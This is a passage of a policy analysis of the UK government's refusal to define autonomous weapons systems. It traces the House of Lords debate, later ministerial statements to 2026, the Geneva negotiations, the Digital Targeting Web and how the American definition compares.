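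The reply also partly explained "context-appropriate", saying that an engagement at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a weapon in a complex urban environment. This goes some way towards separating Phalanx from a weapon that searches for human targets in a city, which the Lords' definitions fail to do. But the government set no minimum level of human involvement for either. The committee had asked for thresholds that would trigger a new legal review when a weapon learns or changes after deployment. Ministers replied that a new review "would be appropriate" if an update materially changed the weapon, but didn't define a material change. They promised more detail in a forthcoming rulebook for the armed forces, *Dependable AI in Defence*, which Drone Wars welcomed as something it had long requested.

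Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubted that human involvement could be relied on so heavily. In Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*, she pointed to Israel's use of Habsora, or the Gospel, a system that designates bombing targets in Gaza. She argued that with such systems human involvement becomes "an accelerated approval process" in which people accept one target after another without much scrutiny. This is a serious problem for the British policy, because an official could count each hurried approval as human involvement. It is also a problem for anyone relying on the "fully autonomous" category, which would not cover a system whose targets a person approves, however quickly.

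Schwarz also criticised the government for dismissing awkward questions by dividing the world into responsible states and irresponsible ones, usually China or Russia. The government had listed Israel among its partners on military AI, and Peter Burt of Drone Wars told the magazine that its promise to hold others to account for illegal or unethical uses was worth little while it supported Israel's war effort.

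### The debate of 19 April 2024

The House of Lords debated the report two months later. The motion was only to take note of the report, so the House did not vote on the definition. According to Hansard (2024), the official record, Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, named an operational definition as the second of his four priorities. He welcomed what the government had accepted on human control, training and its ethics panel, but gave the government's reply only "two cheers". He said Britain could not be "a more serious player" without a definition, and asked whether the minister had changed position on this since February.

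Lord Browne spoke almost entirely about the definition. He said that making policy without one was like making "a suit for a man whose measurements are shrouded in secrecy". He argued that even a provisional definition would be useful, because it would show what the government currently thought and ministers could revise it as the technology changed. He considered NATO's definition of "autonomous", which the government used, only a small step forward because it left words such as "goals" and "parameters" undefined. He also reminded the House of Taddeo's evidence that loose terms let unscrupulous states develop AWS without describing them as such. This is a good reply to ministers' fear that adversaries would exploit a definition, since they can exploit vagueness just as easily.

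Lisvane and Browne, however, both aimed their criticism at the ministry's 2023 evidence, which had complained about terms that had acquired meanings beyond the literal. Neither addressed the fear the government now relied on, that a definition would lead to a ban. Lord Clement-Jones came closer, saying that the lack of a definition allowed the government to claim that it had no fully autonomous weapons, and asking how new international law would threaten British defence interests.

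Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, asked the government to reopen the question because he thought it was difficult to plan for AWS without a meaningful definition. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, speaking for the Labour opposition, was more cautious. She appreciated the government's concern about legal pitfalls but said that the lack of an agreed definition must make conversations with allies and industry harder. She asked whether ministers would consider an agreed framework instead if they found a definition unhelpful. The minister did not take up the suggestion.

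Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons* reported that the House was divided between peers who wanted more caution and those who wanted less restraint. That is accurate for military AI in general, but peers were much less evenly divided on the definition. Only Earl Attlee and the minister explicitly defended the government's refusal. Attlee was "relaxed" about it because a definition might exclude developments that nobody had foreseen.

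Attlee also gave the clearest account of why the war in Ukraine mattered. Each side jams the radio links between the other's drones and their operators. Attlee said that an army fighting for survival will let its drones find and attack targets by themselves, if they can, unless a treaty forbids it, because otherwise it will lose them. Yet he had begun with a reason for keeping a human in charge. An officer who knows that enemy morale is collapsing, and sees tanks parked in the open with their crews sitting round campfires some distance away, understands that the unit has given up, but an AI system might attack it. Clement-Jones remarked that Attlee had "in a sense" argued against himself. The two examples support different conclusions about using such weapons, but neither shows that Britain should avoid defining them.

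Other peers had broader worries about restraint. Lord Houghton said it would be mad not to exploit the advantages of autonomy, and that regulation would constrain Britain in ways many potential enemies would ignore. Lord Stevens of Birmingham thought it a "category mistake" to regulate AI as a separate class of weapon, because it is a range of general-purpose technologies. His objection does not apply to the Lords' definitions, which never mention AI. He preferred to extend the 2023 Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries had endorsed, though not Russia or China.

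The Earl of Erroll gave an example that was missing from the government's reply, the convention against cluster munitions. Britain and many other countries have joined it, but some important military powers, including an ally, have not. He feared that other states would use humanitarian law to "shackle" those who obey it. But he also said that he absolutely agreed with the convention, so even he thought Britain had been right to accept at least one limit that others refused.

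Replying for the government, the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, called the question of a definition "extremely sensitive". He said international humanitarian law already governed these weapons and defining them "will not strengthen their lawful use". He argued that states that wilfully disregard the law could use a definition in negotiations to constrain responsible ones. For the same reason, he opposed swiftly agreeing an international instrument, which "would be a gift to our adversaries". He saw human involvement throughout a system's life as the real safeguard. He promised to answer Clement-Jones's questions about international law by letter.

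Minto then repeated that Britain did not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and did not intend to develop them. Earlier that afternoon, Lord Hamilton had told the House that Phalanx could operate as "a completely automated weapons system", and that he would be surprised if the Navy were not using it as an AWS against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Hamilton was praising the weapon, and nobody accused either man of misleading the House. But peers had no official definition they could use to check whether the two statements were consistent. Lisvane closed the debate by telling Minto that they would have to agree to disagree on some issues, "at least for the time being".

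## What happened without a definition, from 2024 to 2026

Labour won the general election of July 2024, less than three months after the Lords debate. While the party was in opposition, its spokeswoman had asked ministers to consider an agreed framework if they found a definition unhelpful. Labour ministers offered neither a definition nor a framework in their later answers to Parliament on autonomous weapons.

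In October 2024 a peer asked whether Britain supported a treaty on AWS. Lord Coaker replied for the UK Ministry of Defence that Britain would work "constructively and proactively" through the GGE. In June 2025 an MP asked whether the rules on such weapons were adequate. Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, answered that Britain would always comply with IHL, according to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Neither minister adopted a definition, promised to reconsider adopting one or repeated the Conservatives' refusal.

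Officials came closer to reopening the subject in December 2025, when they told the ministry's ethics panel that they wanted to refresh the 2022 approach to AI. They suggested resilience, clearer governance and new technology as possible themes (Ministry of Defence, *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2025). The minutes contain no mention of a definition of AWS. The 2022 policy was still in force in summer 2026, when ministers began to question it.

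### Negotiating in Geneva

The committee had predicted that Britain could not take a full part in international talks without a definition. Since 2023 the GGE has been working on the "elements of an instrument" required by its mandate, meaning the possible contents of an agreement, such as a description of the weapons and the rules for using them. Delegates can draft these elements before deciding whether the agreement will be a treaty or something weaker.

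The GGE's chair has been collecting the elements in a draft known as the rolling text. The May 2025 version characterises a LAWS, roughly, as a weapon combined with technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human stepping in to perform those tasks. This is close to the draft articles that Britain signed in 2023, and to what the Lords called a "fully" autonomous weapon. Britain was therefore negotiating over a broad, technology-agnostic description while it had none of its own.

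In November 2025 an MP asked whether Britain supported negotiations for a treaty in 2027. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, did not say in his written answer whether it did. He called the GGE the appropriate forum because it was "inclusive, expert and consensus based", and described Britain as "an authoritative voice" there. He also said the GGE had made progress in "articulating the key aspects of the issue".

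Doughty was praising his own government, so his answer is weak evidence of British influence. But at the December 2025 meeting, members of the ethics panel that advises the ministry called it a missed opportunity that the Strategic Defence Review, the government's main defence plan of 2025, had not sufficiently recognised the ministry's responsibility for shaping norms and law on military AI. They thought the ministry could be more ambitious, but they did not blame the lack of a definition. Britain had co-sponsored draft articles in both 2023 and 2024 without one.

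The prediction about negotiations therefore looks too strong. Britain took part, and it was cautious about a treaty because it disliked new legal limits, which a definition would not have changed. Britain might have persuaded more governments if it had been able to say which weapons it meant, though nobody can test this.

Events have not given much more support to the government's opposite fear, that a definition would lead to a ban. In May 2026, more than three years after Britain and its allies put a definition in their draft articles, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) wrote that no regulation explicitly banned lethal autonomous weapons. This does not fully refute the government, because the need for consensus slows every proposal, and ministers were worried about political pressure as well as treaties.

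Although the UK still had no official definition, on 5 June 2026 the Conservative peer Baroness Helic pressed ministers on whether they supported efforts to regulate or prohibit fully autonomous weapons (Langford, 2026, *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns*). She argued that such weapons, unlike nuclear ones, are cheap and hard to contain.

### What the government promises

The committee's other prediction was that Britain could not make meaningful policy on AWS without defining them. There is better evidence for this one.

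In March 2026 an MP asked whether the armed forces could legally require AI companies under contract to carry out "fully autonomous lethal operations". Pollard replied in April that the ministry "explicitly rules out" autonomous capabilities that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026), a copy of the exchange on a website that republishes parliamentary records. His reply did not use the word "fully". Ministers would have had to leave that word out if they had accepted the Lords' definitions.

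Pollard's version is more candid than the older pledge, but Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* found the ministry still saying publicly that it had no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon. POST likewise told Parliament that Britain does not currently use lethal autonomous weapons that act without human interference. Whether that is true depends on the definition. Under the American one, a Phalanx that fires by itself while a sailor watches is an autonomous weapon, but a member of Parliament reading the briefing could not know whether POST had counted it.

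The uncertainty began to matter a few weeks after Pollard's answer, when the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining the principle that humans should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional, it said. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but that Britain needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop" when required. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarised the report on 1 June, quoted the argument that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". It added that Russian jamming was a reason for drones in Ukraine to choose their own targets. Earl Attlee had described the same problem to the Lords two years before.

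It is hard to tell how large a change this would be. The 2022 policy did not guarantee that a person would choose every target, and it accepted that ships might have to defend themselves automatically against fast missiles. Carns may have been describing the existing policy, or may have wanted to extend it from missile defence to attacks on people. Making human involvement optional would go further and contradict what Pollard had told Parliament in April.

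The Lords' definition would have made at least part of this clear. It classifies a weapon by what it can do, so a weapon whose crew can turn off human approval is "fully" autonomous even while a person is approving every shot. Ministers could then have said that they wanted to own fully autonomous weapons and explained when commanders might use the autonomous mode. Parliament would have been debating when to allow that use, which is the more important question.

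### Rules that avoid the term

The ministry has written rules for these technologies by defining a different term. On 20 February 2026 it began a review of the safety and operational regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems. To set the review's scope, it defined an autonomous system as one that senses, decides and acts with "some degree of independent decision making", according to *Call for evidence* (2026), a notice from techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

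This definition covers much more than weapons. A bomb-disposal robot that finds its own way round an obstacle would fit it, and so would Phalanx. Like the Lords' "varying degrees", "some degree" sets no minimum. Still, officials wrote a definition when they needed to tell companies which products a review covered, and an imperfect one was good enough for that purpose.

Ministers promised the ministry's main AI rulebook, *Dependable AI in Defence*, in February 2024 and published it that November as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). It sets requirements for AI across the ministry, from design to use, and makes senior officers responsible for making sure their organisations meet them. A team building software to sort intelligence reports has to consider its risks, as does a team building an armed drone. JSP 936 can therefore work without a definition of AWS, and it also covers the targeting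 software that most definitions of AWS leave out.

But the ministry has only replaced one disputed term with another. Laura Nolan had warned the committee that people tend to stop calling software AI once it becomes routine. In December 2025 members of the ethics panel suggested that the ministry clarify its definitions of AI because of "AI washing", the marketing of ordinary products as AI. A rulebook for AI and a definition of AWS would also each cover some systems that the other leaves out. For example, a gun that follows fixed rules may choose and attack targets without using anything an engineer would call AI.

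### The Digital Targeting Web

The ministry's largest project in this area shows why it matters where a definition draws the boundary of a weapon. The Digital Targeting Web is a planned network connecting sensors, "deciders" and "effectors", which carry out the attack. The 2025 defence review promised more than £1 billion for it, with a first version due in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. The sum had grown to £1.8 billion by the summer of 2026, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). Those in charge of the project want to find and strike targets "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries", a phrase Noah Sylvia quotes in *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a study from the defence research institute RUSI.

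POST describes the web as support for human decisions. In one of its two imaginary examples, a warship detects drones approaching a British base and shoots some of them down. The ship automatically sends its data to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a nearby jet to destroy the rest. The jet's attack is not "fully" autonomous under the Lords' definition, because people intervene between detection and firing. It is probably "partially" autonomous, because machines help to identify the targets. The ship's gun might be fully autonomous, depending on its mode and on whether shooting at drones counts as "lethal force".

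In POST's other example, a radar detects what may be an enemy tank, and the web alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is near enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby, which might be artillery or an armed drone. The example doesn't specify who gives the order to fire. If the commander does, the system is partially autonomous, but if the match goes straight to an armed drone that attacks, the combination is fully autonomous, even if no single part of it is. The Lords' definition doesn't settle which arrangement is acceptable, but it draws attention to how the decision to fire is made.

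A definition based on critical functions works only if the whole network counts as one weapon system. The ministry could classify the radar, the matching software and the drone separately and find that none of them performs all the critical functions. The committee did not address this possibility, but any British definition written now would have to.

Software that recommends targets raises a different problem. Drone Wars UK reported that the British Army has given contracts to 26 companies for AI to support the "Decide" part of targeting. Chris Cole, the group's director, told Computer Weekly that faster decisions erode human oversight and "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". "Inevitably" is too strong, since better information might also prevent mistakes. Pollard defended the government's position in February 2026, writing that AI in targeting "does not diminish the requirement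 for robust human judgement" (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026)), but that requirement does not ensure that officers have time to exercise judgement.

Two attacks in 2026 show the difference between these problems. In July a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, discuss this alongside an American strike on a school in Iran. An algorithm reportedly selected the school, allegedly from outdated data, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. The Lords' "fully" autonomous category would cover the Russian drone but not the school strike, which could count as "partially" autonomous only if the targeting software is considered part of the weapon.

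### The ethics panel

Alex Blanchard of SIPRI, who had analysed the British definition with Taddeo in 2022, explained the second kind of case to the ministry's ethics panel in December 2025. A targeting program may mistake a civilian for a fighter, but its error does harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. He therefore advised the ministry to ask whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. In the discussion, the panel also heard a concern that if armed forces build more and more of their legal checks around what machines require, human judgement may eventually become secondary without anyone having decided that it should.

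This is useful advice, and it supplies some of the detail missing from "context-appropriate human involvement". But the ministry had few opportunities to hear it. Under the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Expert Advisory Panel TORs* (2020), the panel can advise and challenge but cannot make decisions. It held its tenth meeting in February 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025), and did not meet again for more than nine months. The 2020 terms made the ministry's most senior civil servant the panel's chair. By December 2025, a reorganisation had left the future chair unconfirmed, and the chief scientific adviser was standing in.

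Members asked for more frequent meetings, and officials agreed to draw up a schedule. Taddeo and Moyes, the panel's two critics of the ministry, were present. The minutes record suggestions to explain "AI Assurance" and "Responsible AI" but no request to define AWS. Panel members may have raised the definition elsewhere, or may have decided that other safeguards mattered more. Either way, a policy that leaves so much to case-by-case judgement needs regular outside scrutiny, which the panel could not provide.

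### The American definition under strain

The United States has had an official definition, as the Lords wanted for the UK, since 2012, so its experience is a fair test of both sides' claims. The Pentagon directive that defines the weapons also requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a comparison of allied policies on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The requirement applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so a contractor cannot avoid it by disputing how a weapon is classified. But "appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as the British "context-appropriate", so having a definition did not give the Americans a clearer standard of human control.

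Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that by July 2026 the Pentagon's effort to put AI into weapons had exposed a "critical gap": people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan recommended updating the definitions but keeping their basic structure.

The dispute gives some support to the Ministry of Defence's 2023 warning that a definition could "quickly" go out of date, although the American wording had by then lasted 14 years with one word removed. Lord Lisvane had expected that any definition would need revision. He told Airforce Technology that if something "wholly unforeseen" appeared, governments would also need to agree on how to amend the text. Such revision is a normal part of having written rules, and the British ministry has faced a similar task since it decided that its 2022 policy needed refreshing.

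Britain will have trouble staying out of the American argument. In September 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States, which Cole and Wilkinson say is partly meant to help the two countries' forces work together. British officers will plan operations with allies whose rules divide weapons into autonomous and semi-autonomous. In 2023 Noam Lubell told the Lords that the two governments had sometimes described the same systems in opposite ways, and Britain still has no official definition to help resolve the difference.
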